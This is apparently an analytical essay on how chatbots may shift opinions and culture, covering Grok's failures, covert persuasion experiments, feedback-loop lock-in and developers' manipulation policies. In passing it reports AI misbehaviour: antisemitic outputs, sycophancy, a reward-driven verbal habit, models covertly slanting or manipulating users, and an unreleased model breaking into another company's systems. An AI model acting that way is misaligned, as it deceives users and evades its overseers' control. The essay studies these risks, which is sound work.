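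xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor its answers day and night, VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reported. Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to other code at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought outdated instructions back into use, and it stayed live for 16 hours. Musk had first given a different explanation, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". Users again played a large part in discovering the problem. xAI thanked the "millions of users on X" who helped identify it, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported.

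The July failure shows a limit of publishing a chatbot's instructions. Other code may add to them before the chatbot answers, so readers may not see everything the chatbot is told.

Unlike the sycophantic GPT-4o, Grok pushed everyone who saw these answers in the same direction, so *c* was high. Each person's views probably changed little, because people become suspicious of a chatbot that answers a question about baseball by talking about South Africa. Some may even have become less likely to believe the claim. No one surveyed Grok's users before and after either episode, so this is only a guess.

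### Changes to a government chatbot in 2026

A milder case came in September 2026, when the US government launched a chatbot on its website America.gov. When Associated Press reporters asked it about the 2020 presidential election, it replied that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome. President Trump, who says he won that election, was still speaking at the launch event when the chatbot began replying that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when the reporters asked whether he had been impeached, according to *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert et al., 2026). The next day, some users still got answers while others got refusals, according to *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026).

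It was unclear whether the administration had ordered the change, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The White House said only that it would keep updating the site. The chatbot still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever, so any attempt to protect him from correction was incomplete.

Reporters noticed the change because they had asked the same question twice. Someone who first asked it the next day might have seen only a government chatbot declining to discuss past elections, which looks like ordinary caution. A refusal is much less conspicuous than Grok's outbursts, and it gives the user no claim to fact-check.

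### A habit that spread over several months

The best-documented gradual change is in OpenAI's models, which increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. After a safety researcher asked for a check of the model's verbal habits to include the two words, OpenAI found that mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, according to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings*. The company traced the habit to its training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally given high rewards to such metaphors. OpenAI writes in *Where the goblins came from* that the habit "crept in subtly", unlike faults that show up in a failed test.

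Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the investigation found the first link to the cause only after an even larger rise in the habit, which followed the release of GPT-5.4. In late April 2026, OpenAI was still using an instruction against the habit in its coding tool. The harmless quirk had therefore lasted more than five months and through several models, compared with days for the sycophantic update and hours for Grok's outbursts.

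The difference suggests that the known incidents are a biased sample. People quickly notice a chatbot that praises Hitler, and a computer can count an odd word like "goblin". But if a chatbot slightly slanted its answers about family duty in one conversation in 500, someone who had ten conversations a week would see the slant about once a year, with no second answer to compare it with. The famous failures ended quickly, but that is not evidence that developers would catch a subtle slant quickly, or that such slants are common.

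### Convergence in speech, writing and opinion

Chatbots' verbal habits can spread to the people who use them. Early versions of ChatGPT often used "delve", and the word soon became more common in scientists' abstracts. This is weak evidence that the scientists picked up the habit, because they may have pasted in text that ChatGPT wrote. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) therefore examined unscripted speech from 1,326 episodes of technology and science podcasts.

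The largest study of this kind is *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), who have since extended it to April 2026. They transcribed podcasts and kept 824,634 episodes that a classifier judged to be spontaneous. To find the words that ChatGPT favours, they had OpenAI's models edit texts people wrote before ChatGPT existed, then recorded which words became more common.

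A rise in "delve" after November 2022 could still have had another cause, so the researchers built a synthetic control. They took words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses and found the weighted mixture whose popularity had most closely followed that of "delve" in the years before ChatGPT. This mixture estimates how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. For example, if the estimate is 50 of every 1,000 episodes and people actually say the word in 72, its use is 44% higher than expected.

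Use of the word rose in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%. It rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the increase in education was not quite statistically significant. It rose by only 9% in a general sample of podcasts and fell slightly in sports podcasts. We would expect this pattern if the word spread from the people who used ChatGPT first.

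Two further checks make other explanations less likely. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the comparison words, only about 1% of those words departed from their predicted paths as strongly as "delve" did. The researchers also tested various earlier months as false release dates for ChatGPT. Use of the words ChatGPT favours most accelerated only around the real date. Of the 36 words it favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a clear margin.

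In an experiment with 496 people, participants picked up a chatbot's word choices after a short conversation. They played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had told to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

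In the podcasts, the rise of "delve" reversed. Its use peaked around mid-2024, as people began to joke about it as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models used it less. By early 2026 it was 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. The fall in the general sample was much larger than the earlier rise of 9%, so people there may have started to avoid the word, or the comparison words may have become a worse guide to the expected level after more than three years. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed more common than expected. People seem able to correct an influence once they recognise it, but most of the words never became well known enough for people to do so.

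Experiments also find that AI help can reduce variety in people's writing. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a study in which Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with one trained on human feedback. Essays written with the feedback-trained model were more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that Doshi and Hauser found ideas from AI made individual stories better but more similar to one another. Each writer has a good reason to accept the help, and the loss of variety appears only when someone compares many writers.

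The effect probably varies from person to person. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research finding that students who already enjoyed writing tend to add their own thinking to AI text, while those who struggled are more likely to adopt it wholesale. Many studies also overstate what is known about people, because they compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by humans. They show that AI text is less varied, but this affects human writing only to the extent that people use AI text without much change.

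None of this shows that opinions are converging. People have no reason to resist saying "mug", but they may have strong reasons to resist a new view of what they owe their parents. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, which found that AI made the writing more uniform but didn't change its core content. The essay experiments come closer to being evidence about opinions, since some of the lost variety was in the arguments, but people can make an argument in an essay without believing it.

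Researchers could look for convergence in opinion polls that began before 2022. If people's answers were becoming more alike, the standard deviation would shrink even if the average stayed the same. Separating AI's effect from other trends would be harder than it was for "delve". Yakura and colleagues could choose from thousands of words and follow them month by month, while most long-running surveys repeat a few dozen questions every year or two. A war or an election can also move many opinions at once, including those researchers would want to use for comparison.

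## How individual shifts could add up during rapid AI progress

Velez and colleagues found that one open argument changed opinions far more than eight weeks of covert hints. Which method would change a whole population more depends on how many people each one reaches. Tadepalli reports that 1.7% of the people one campaign targeted answered its chatbot. Suppose that all of them went on to have a conversation as effective as the overt one about universal basic income (UBI), which raised support for the chatbot's side by 21 percentage points. The average shift across everyone the campaign targeted would be

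0.017 × 21 = 0.36 points

If everyone instead used the same assistant, and it covertly argued for one side as the stealth chatbot did, the average shift would be 1 point, nearly three times as large, even though each person would barely change. That figure already allows for the 40% of users who never heard the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that exposure to digital content varies much more than its persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion.

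### Varying the assumptions

The 1-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. If we treat the uncertainty as a bell curve and start with no view about the answer, there is about a 70% chance that the assistant's effect is larger than the campaign's. The full attitude scale gives a clearer result because it also counts people whose views shifted without changing from no to yes. On that scale, the stealth effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the overt effect was 0.36. Multiplying 0.36 by 1.7% gives 0.006, less than a fifth of the stealth effect. The chance that the assistant's effect is larger rises to about 94%.

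Exposure also varies a lot. Only about 0.9% of Wisconsin voters replied to a campaign chatbot, based on figures in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). No assistant reaches everyone, because only about half of US adults use chatbots, and those who do don't all use the same one.

| Scenario | Calculation | Average shift, in points | 95% interval |
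|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot, 1.7% reply | 0.017 × 21 | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.42 |
| Campaign chatbot, 0.9% reply | 0.009 × 21 | 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.22 |
| Biased assistant, everyone uses it | 1 × 1 | 1.0 | −1.6 to 3.7 |
| Biased assistant, half of adults use it | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 to 1.9 |
| Biased assistant, half of adults use chatbots and 40% of those use this one | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 |

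The biased assistant has to reach 36% of adults to match the campaign with the higher reply rate. The campaign would need a reply rate of about 4.8% to match an assistant that everyone uses. The vendor's reply rate of 5–10% in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* is higher, but most of those replies didn't lead to anything like the overt conversation.

All these figures probably overstate how far a company could shift opinion by pushing everyone the same way, because Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue against each person's existing view. Of the 1,422 people in the stealth group, 855 already supported UBI, so a company promoting it would have had only the other 40% to win over. Opponents of UBI also moved more than supporters did (0.057 standard deviations versus 0.022), probably because arguments for the policy were easier to slip in than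 arguments against it.

Rival models reduce the overall shift if they lean in different directions. Suppose four equally popular assistants each have a one-point lean, in a direction set by chance. The leans cancel out completely three times in eight. Half the time, three assistants lean one way and one leans the other, which leaves a net shift of half a point. One time in eight, all four lean the same way and the full point remains. But if half of each lean comes from training text that all the developers use, adding more rivals can cancel only the other half.

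Persistence is the hardest input to set. Suppose that every two months of use adds one point, and that a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives the next two months. The total then levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − *r*), which is 1.7 points if *r* is 40% and 5 points if it is 80%. Real persuasion doesn't fade at a constant rate, though, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 15% of the change remained at a follow-up typically ten months later. If that remainder never faded, each year of use would add 0.9 lasting points, or 9 points in a decade. Given the follow-up's margin of error, the ten-year total could be anywhere from about 2 to 15 points. If each remainder disappeared after two years, together they would never add up to more than about 2 points.

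No experiment has followed people long enough to show which of these cases is right. The 15% figure also comes from overt conversations, and a passing remark about UBI may have no lasting effect. The weekly surveys in the stealth experiment showed no growth.

Today's models could produce a large shift without becoming more persuasive. The 0.2 points in the last row of the table would double to 0.4 if all adults used chatbots, and would reach 1 if the biased assistant also took over the whole market. If people also discussed the slanted subject itself, as they did in the researchers' preliminary experiment on social media, the shift might be five times larger, or 5 points, because that experiment produced a shift of 0.17 standard deviations instead of 0.034. Each step is possible, but nobody has observed all three together, and a slant is easier to notice when people discuss the subject at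 length.

### When models learn from the people they influence

The assistant's lean, which we have treated as fixed so far, can also change. Developers train new models on what people write and which answers they prefer, so a change in users' views can affect the next model, which then influences users again. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of this loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.

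In their model, one AI and many people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Everyone keeps making their own measurements, which contain random errors, and also hears what the AI believes. Each belief comes with a precision, which is high when the believer is confident. A person combines the two sources like this:

new belief = (*p* × *m* + *h* × *q* × *b*) ÷ (*p* + *h* × *q*)

Here *m* is the average of the person's own measurements, with precision *p*; *b* is the AI's belief, with precision *q*; and *h* is how much the person trusts the AI. The precision of the new belief is *p* + *h* × *q*. The AI updates in the same way, using the beliefs of all its users.

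Suppose the woman with the frail mother wants to know how many hours of care a week someone in her mother's condition needs. From her own experience, she estimates 20, with a precision of 2. The AI's estimate is 30, with a precision of 6, but she gives that precision only half weight (*h* = 0.5). Her new estimate is (2 × 20 + 3 × 30) ÷ 5, or 26 hours, with a precision of 5. When she tells the AI this, it counts her answer as new evidence, although much of it comes from the AI's own earlier answer. When the AI then gives her its updated estimate, she also counts it as new evidence, although it is partly based on her own.

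Whether this double counting gets out of hand depends on the number of users, *n*, and on how much the AI trusts each of them, *a*. One unit of confidence in the AI's belief passes to *n* people, each of whom discounts it by *h*. It then comes back from each of them, discounted by *a*. After the round trip it has become

*n* × *a* × *h*

If this is less than 1, old confidence fades, new measurements come to outweigh it, and everybody ends up at the truth. If it is more than 1, old confidence grows faster than new evidence arrives, and early random errors are never corrected. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group then has no chance of converging on the truth, however long it keeps measuring. They also simulated the loop 15 times at each of three values. At 0.9, beliefs approached the truth. At exactly 1, they still did, but people became overconfident. At 1.1, every run settled on a wrong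 answer.

With 100 users, the threshold is crossed once *a* and *h* are both above 0.1, which seems to require very little trust. With a billion users it would require almost none, which should make us suspicious of the model. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give less weight to each opinion as a group grows. If the AI treats all its users together as one source, as reliable as itself, then *a* is 1 ÷ *n* and the threshold becomes *h* = 1. The group then goes wrong only if people trust the AI more than they trust their own evidence. Few people would trust today's chatbots that much on a matter they know well, but it could be sensible for each person to trust a much more capable AI that much, so the result is more relevant to rapid progress than to the present.

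The proof also doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. If thousands of people start with independent errors, their early average may be very close to the truth, and the group could become certain of 25.1 hours when the answer is 25. A bias the AI had from the start would do more damage. And the model requires a true value that people can measure, which is hard to supply for a question such as what adult children owe their parents.

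The researchers simulated opinions expressed in words using 100 agents, all played by a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held views on four contested subjects taken from r/ChangeMyView, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model read all their views and announced a summary, and the agents revised their opinions. Over many rounds, the group converged near one end of the scale on all four subjects. Simple averaging would have left it near the middle, so the models seem to have strengthened views as they passed them on. But the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. People are also influenced by friends, and they are often harder to persuade than a small language model.

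The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend bent downwards each of the three times the site switched to an updated model. A separate analysis of the heaviest users also pointed towards less variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant.

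An updated model differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. It may be better at some tasks, so people may use it for those tasks more often, which would change what they type without changing what they think. The researchers call their evidence early-stage and suggest that AI companies could test the idea properly by randomly assigning users to different model versions.

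Rapid progress could speed up the feedback loop between models and their users, because developers would replace models more often and people would have better reasons to trust them. It could also weaken the loop on factual questions, if AI systems ran experiments and gathered evidence that didn't come from their users. Experiments can't settle moral questions, so models would keep learning those answers mainly from people or from other models.

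### MacAskill and Davidson on AI character

Developers, as well as users, affect which way a model leans. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue in *The importance of AI character* that developers' decisions about how their models behave could have an enormous effect on society. By "character" they mean an AI's stable dispositions in ethically significant situations, such as how honest or obedient it is. They count dispositions that come from standing instructions and filters as well as from training.

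MacAskill and Davidson expect AI to take part in almost all of the world's important decisions by advising leaders, drafting laws and running organisations. In a few cases, a single response could matter a great deal. They compare these cases to the moment in 1983 when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it. In most cases the stakes are low, such as when someone asks how to vote, but hundreds of millions of these conversations could add up. Because AI companies can choose from a very wide range of characters for their models, they compare such a company to someone hiring the entire future workforce.

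They then consider what they see as the main objection, that developers have much less choice than this suggests. A company whose AI annoys customers, alarms the public or refuses to help the army will lose business to one whose AI does not. Competition might also lead companies to let users customise the AI's character, so that it reflects users' tastes instead of the developer's. Human instructions further limit the effect of character. If a task has one correct answer, the AI can only give it or withhold it, and a determined user will ignore the AI's advice or modify the model. Differences in character would then have only a marginal effect.

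MacAskill and Davidson accept that this narrows the possibilities considerably, but they give four replies:

- Competition leaves room for variety. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already behave differently and all have users. If AI progress is fast, there may be only a handful of leading companies, or one, and too little time for the market to punish choices that cost a company only a little. Users' goals are often vague too. Someone who asks how to vote may have weak opinions and be happy with many kinds of answer.
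- Some changes would cost a company almost nothing and bring large benefits. Customers don't choose an assistant for how it would behave in a constitutional crisis, because they hardly ever see one.
- Early choices can affect later constraints. If people get used to AI with ethical commitments, they may be shocked by one that helps with anything legal. If they get used to AI as a pure tool, they may resent one that objects. Today's models will also help to build their successors.
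- Governments will eventually demand a say in how powerful AI behaves. Working out acceptable terms beforehand would be safer than doing it in a crisis.

The point about vague goals seems right, and it applies to the woman with the job offer. She wants help with a decision but hasn't said how much weight to give her mother's needs. Neither competition nor her instructions settle that, so someone has to choose. But the point about governments is only about when and how outsiders will impose constraints, so it doesn't show that developers have much freedom.

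The rest depends largely on forecasts. MacAskill and Davidson offer no measurements to show that the market will shrink to a few companies, or that it will react too slowly to correct them. Their argument is also hard to reconcile with the experiments on flattery, in which more than half of users preferred the sycophantic chatbot. Market pressure might push all companies toward flattery, and a developer that resisted might lose customers. Companies could more easily maintain differences on questions that users care less about, such as how an assistant weighs duty to parents against a career. People are also least likely to notice those differences.

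In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill adds that people will probably trust AI advisers more over time and hand over more of their decisions to them. He says a handful of companies, and often only a few people within each, currently decide how the AI will use that discretion.

### Culture that depends less on people

MacAskill and Davidson worry about the choices of a small number of people, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how culture could drift away from human interests without anybody choosing it. The paper treats ideas, customs and values as variants that compete to spread, somewhat as genes do. Many harmful variants have spread widely, but until now all of them have needed people to carry them. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear along with them, which limited the damage.

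AI could weaken that limit because it can write, recommend, summarise and discuss ideas without a human host. Ideas might then spread because AI systems reproduce them easily, whether or not they benefit people. The researchers' example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so the personality entered the text that companies use to train models. Sydney did little harm, but a few lines of prompting could later produce the same personality in other companies' models.

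Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to speed up cultural change. Societies have slowly learned to recognise spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds, and they call these defences cultural "antibodies". If AI generates and tests new ideas much faster than people can, a harmful one may spread widely before anyone has learned to resist it. The word "delve" gives a rough idea of the normal pace. People took about a year and a half to turn against it, even though the habit was easy to notice and required no courage to give up.

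In the milder version of their scenario, human culture flourishes but loses its influence. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, while the states around them make most of the important decisions. In the extreme version, AI systems make culture mostly for one another. The researchers argue that the usual remedies could fail together, since companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence both governments and public opinion.

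This account doesn't depend on chatbots being persuasive, so small effects in persuasion experiments don't count strongly against it. But nearly all of it is conjecture. *Gradual Disempowerment* contains no estimate of how fast the drift would be, and most evidence that culture is becoming more machine-made is about how much text machines produce, not what people value. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is reasonable if we are asking what would happen if AI advanced quickly. Even then, people who felt they were losing their culture might interrupt the process through boycotts, laws or simple dislike, and anyone defending the scenario has to explain why those reactions would fail.

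### Decisions, values and power

According to these arguments, chatbot influence could cause three harms, any of which could occur without the others: worse collective decisions while AI is changing society, values that become fixed too early, and power for whoever controls the model.

Bad advice can lead to bad decisions even if its effect fades within weeks. Suppose a country normally makes four major decisions about a new technology in a decade, and it takes a year to notice and correct a slant in its chatbots. On average, the slant affects fewer than one of those decisions. If rapid progress means the country makes all four in one year, the slant could affect every one, even though it is no larger and takes no longer to correct.

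The direction of individual shifts matters less here, since a country can decide badly because its citizens are misinformed in many different ways. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The harm also doesn't always require many users, and an average over the whole population would count a head of state as one person. In a scenario from Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, a head of state asks her AI chief of staff to plan the seizure of part of an allied country. One version of the AI praises her courage and starts work, while another tells her that the plan has serious problems.

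Value lock-in requires much more. The shift would have to last, most people would have to move in the same direction, and society would have to lose the ability to change course. Lock-in could do harm even if the values seem good by today's standards. A society that had fixed its morality in 1750 would probably have kept slavery, and many of its members would have considered that morality enlightened. We may also hold views that our descendants would reject for equally good reasons, if they still had the chance to work out those reasons.

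Chatbots alone probably could not remove that chance. Developers can retrain a model, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. Lock-in becomes more plausible if the people deciding whether to change the models rely on those same models for advice, and if each generation of AI helps to train the next. Qiu and colleagues describe one way confidence could then keep growing without new evidence. A ruler or company that controlled the models could also deliberately prevent changes. We have no measurement of how likely any of this is. The best evidence of lasting moral change covers two weeks and dilemmas that people had already answered.

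Control of a widely used model can give someone power even if the public's values hardly change. In a referendum that would otherwise end 50.5% to 49.5%, someone who could use the model to move one voter in a hundred to the losing side would reverse the result. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich campaigns, companies or states might have better access to the most capable systems. Or everyone might have equal access, and the suppliers would gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Opening up access would address only the first problem.

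An assistant's owner can also gain power while the assistant improves people's decisions. If the assistant always gave accurate and balanced advice, people would be right to rely on it, and that reliance would enable the owner to mislead them later.

### How AI advice could improve collective judgement

Anything that spreads a slant could also spread good information. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* is deliberately focused on the dangers of deference, but below its threshold the same loop lets people benefit from evidence others have gathered. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that fact-rich persuasion could leave citizens better informed, and that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with wealthy opponents. They add that we should compare AI with the messages it replaces, many of which are already selective or misleading.

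Some experimental evidence supports this. *BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher) randomly assigned California voters to use either a chatbot or an ordinary digital voter guide to answer questions about the state's November 2024 ballot measures. People who used the chatbot, which had access to the official guide, did better on in-depth questions. Macdonald (2026) describes similar work by Semra Sevi, whose voting-advice chatbot does not try to persuade anyone. Sevi considers the knowledge people gained a good outcome in itself. Both chatbots were designed for the narrow task of informing voters, so they show what is possible more than what a general assistant does by default.

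In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford thinks it's good that models persuade best with facts, but he warns that rival groups might compete to find, distort or invent them. The groups might then try to take over the institutions that produce facts, so that the ones they favor end up in the models. He doesn't expect facts to lose all their value, partly because some corruption doesn't mean complete corruption.

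A group can make worse judgements even when each of its members makes better ones. Suppose that 1,001 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each has a 60% chance of getting it right, independently of the others. The majority will almost always be right because individual mistakes tend to cancel out, a result the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785. If they all instead follow one AI that is right 90% of the time, each voter is more likely to be right than before, but the majority is wrong one time in ten.

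This example exaggerates the danger because real voters don't make independent mistakes. They share newspapers, parties and prejudices, so a majority may already be wrong more often than one time in ten. In that case, the AI would reduce errors. AIs with different weaknesses would reduce them further, as long as people consulted several and thought about why the answers differed.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, suggested that many people would find it disturbing for an AI to weigh their request against its aim of making them a better person. MacAskill answered that he would give AI some broad and uncontroversial concern for others, but would have it help people reflect on their own values rather than promote a particular moral theory. People would probably mind less if they could see the AI's aims and switch them off. But there is no obvious line between helping someone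 reflect and steering them, since the choice of the next question can favour one conclusion. Researchers could test for this by giving the same reflective assistant to people who start with opposite views and checking whether their views all move in the same direction.

### What rapid progress might change

AI has already relaxed the limit on conversation time that Barnes described in *Risks from AI persuasion*. We also have a little evidence about how trust develops. During the four weeks before Velez and colleagues introduced any persuasion, average trust in their new service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. We can't infer from either finding how people would treat a far more capable assistant after several years. The table separates what people have measured from what they expect rapid progress to do.

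| Factor | Measured so far | What rapid progress might do | Basis for that expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent with AI | 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier | Make AI advice a routine part of most decisions | Extrapolated from growing use |
| Trust | A small rise over four weeks on one new service | Lead people to follow advice that they cannot check | Conjectured |
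| Persuasive skill | About 1.6 points more per conversation for each tenfold increase in training compute | Bring further small gains from larger models | Extrapolated from past models |
| Persuasive skill, with new training methods | No sudden jump so far | Make AI far more persuasive than any person | Conjectured |
| Concentration of suppliers | One company reports 1.2 billion weekly users | Leave one company, or a few similar ones, advising most people | Conjectured |
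| Time for correction | Known faults have lasted from a few hours to more than five months | Force societies to make major decisions before they notice a slant | Conjectured |

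## How developers, governments and researchers assess the risk

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list the capabilities they consider most dangerous and what they will do if a model reaches them. They broadly agree about biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not about persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, and Google added "harmful manipulation" to its own five months later.

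### OpenAI's changing position

In its first Preparedness Framework, written in 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories and rated models from low to critical in each. Its policy was to release only models that rated medium or below with safeguards in place. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium for persuasion when it dropped the category.

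OpenAI gave its o1 model that rating because it wrote arguments about as persuasive as people's but did not outperform the best human writers. Newer models have since beaten champion debaters in typed conversation. Under the old rules, OpenAI would at least have had to consider whether these models had reached the high level, and if they had, it could not have released them without reducing the risk. It's uncertain whether they would have qualified, because OpenAI's comparison with human persuaders used written arguments, not conversations.

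OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI did not explain which criteria persuasion failed to meet, but the last seems the hardest, since public opinion usually changes slowly and can change back. Value lock-in would be irremediable, but nobody can measure how close a society is to it. The criteria therefore tend to exclude slow harms, even those that might eventually become large.

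OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", OpenAI's label for possible severe risks that don't yet meet its criteria. That seems a fair complaint, because difficulty in measuring a risk is a good reason to study it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for separately ending its requirement to test fine-tuned versions of models. This matters for persuasion too, because further training can make models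 much more persuasive.

In May 2026, OpenAI returned to manipulation in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and defines it as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. It sets three levels of capability for cyberattacks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Its general rule is not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but the framework doesn't specify what test result would make the risk of manipulation unacceptable.

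OpenAI announced in August that it would also rewrite the Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed to be reaching the critical level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes planned changes to monitoring, alignment and security, and does not mention persuasion. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers sandboxes for research, alignment tests before internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Misuse can include influence operations, which OpenAI already investigates. So the late-2026 revision does not appear to have reversed the 2025 decision, and the May document remains OpenAI's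 clearest statement on manipulation.

### Google's threshold and the tests behind it

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google, like OpenAI, calls its approach exploratory.

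Google tests each new frontier model before its first public release. It sets an alert threshold below the critical level, and if a model crosses it, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. Google can still release a model that reaches the critical level, but only after preparing a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and getting approval from an internal governance body. That body may take into account that rival models are just as manipulative and less well protected. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every company reasoned this way, each could use the others' models to justify its own releases while the total risk grew.

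The framework recommends only moderate protection against theft for such a model. Google's reasons are that manipulation does harm more slowly than the other dangers and that society can defend itself. Both reasons are plausible at today's pace of AI progress, but less so if progress is very fast.

Google classifies manipulation as a misuse risk, which it defines as harm by "threat actors" who exploit a model. An unintended bias, like the one in the opening example, falls outside this definition. Google also considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. Its controls may well be stronger than those at xAI, which blamed unauthorised changes for two of Grok's failures, but outsiders cannot verify this.

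The tests behind the threshold are more substantial than those of most developers. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers randomly assigned participants to a model explicitly told to manipulate them, a model without that instruction, or a comparison group without AI. They measured changes in beliefs and behaviour, for example in simulated investments or choices between dietary supplements. The models were least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another. Results also differed between countries, so a company can't assume that its findings in one country hold in another.

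The researchers also counted how often models used manipulative tactics. Models used them most when told to, but using them more often did not consistently make a model more successful. A company therefore can't estimate harm just by counting tactics in transcripts. A model's willingness to manipulate people still matters, because a model that refuses is safer than one that tries and sometimes succeeds. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tests this willingness by measuring whether models attempt to persuade people on harmful topics.

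Google concluded from its tests that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. In the conspiracy experiments, the model raised belief in a theory by 16 points when told to promote it. These results are compatible because the threshold requires severe harm. But Google's published definition doesn't specify how many points or people would count as a "substantial" change, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusion.

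### European law and the International AI Safety Report

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the underlying law, the AI Act, binds them either way. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, and it emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. This description fits stealth persuasion better than OpenAI's definition does.

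Signatories have to assess the risk, define the levels at which it becomes unacceptable, and hold back a model if they cannot reduce the risk enough. The EU does not set these levels, so each company largely decides what triggers action. OpenAI's public document has no level for manipulation, but it summarizes the framework the company keeps for the EU, which may contain more.

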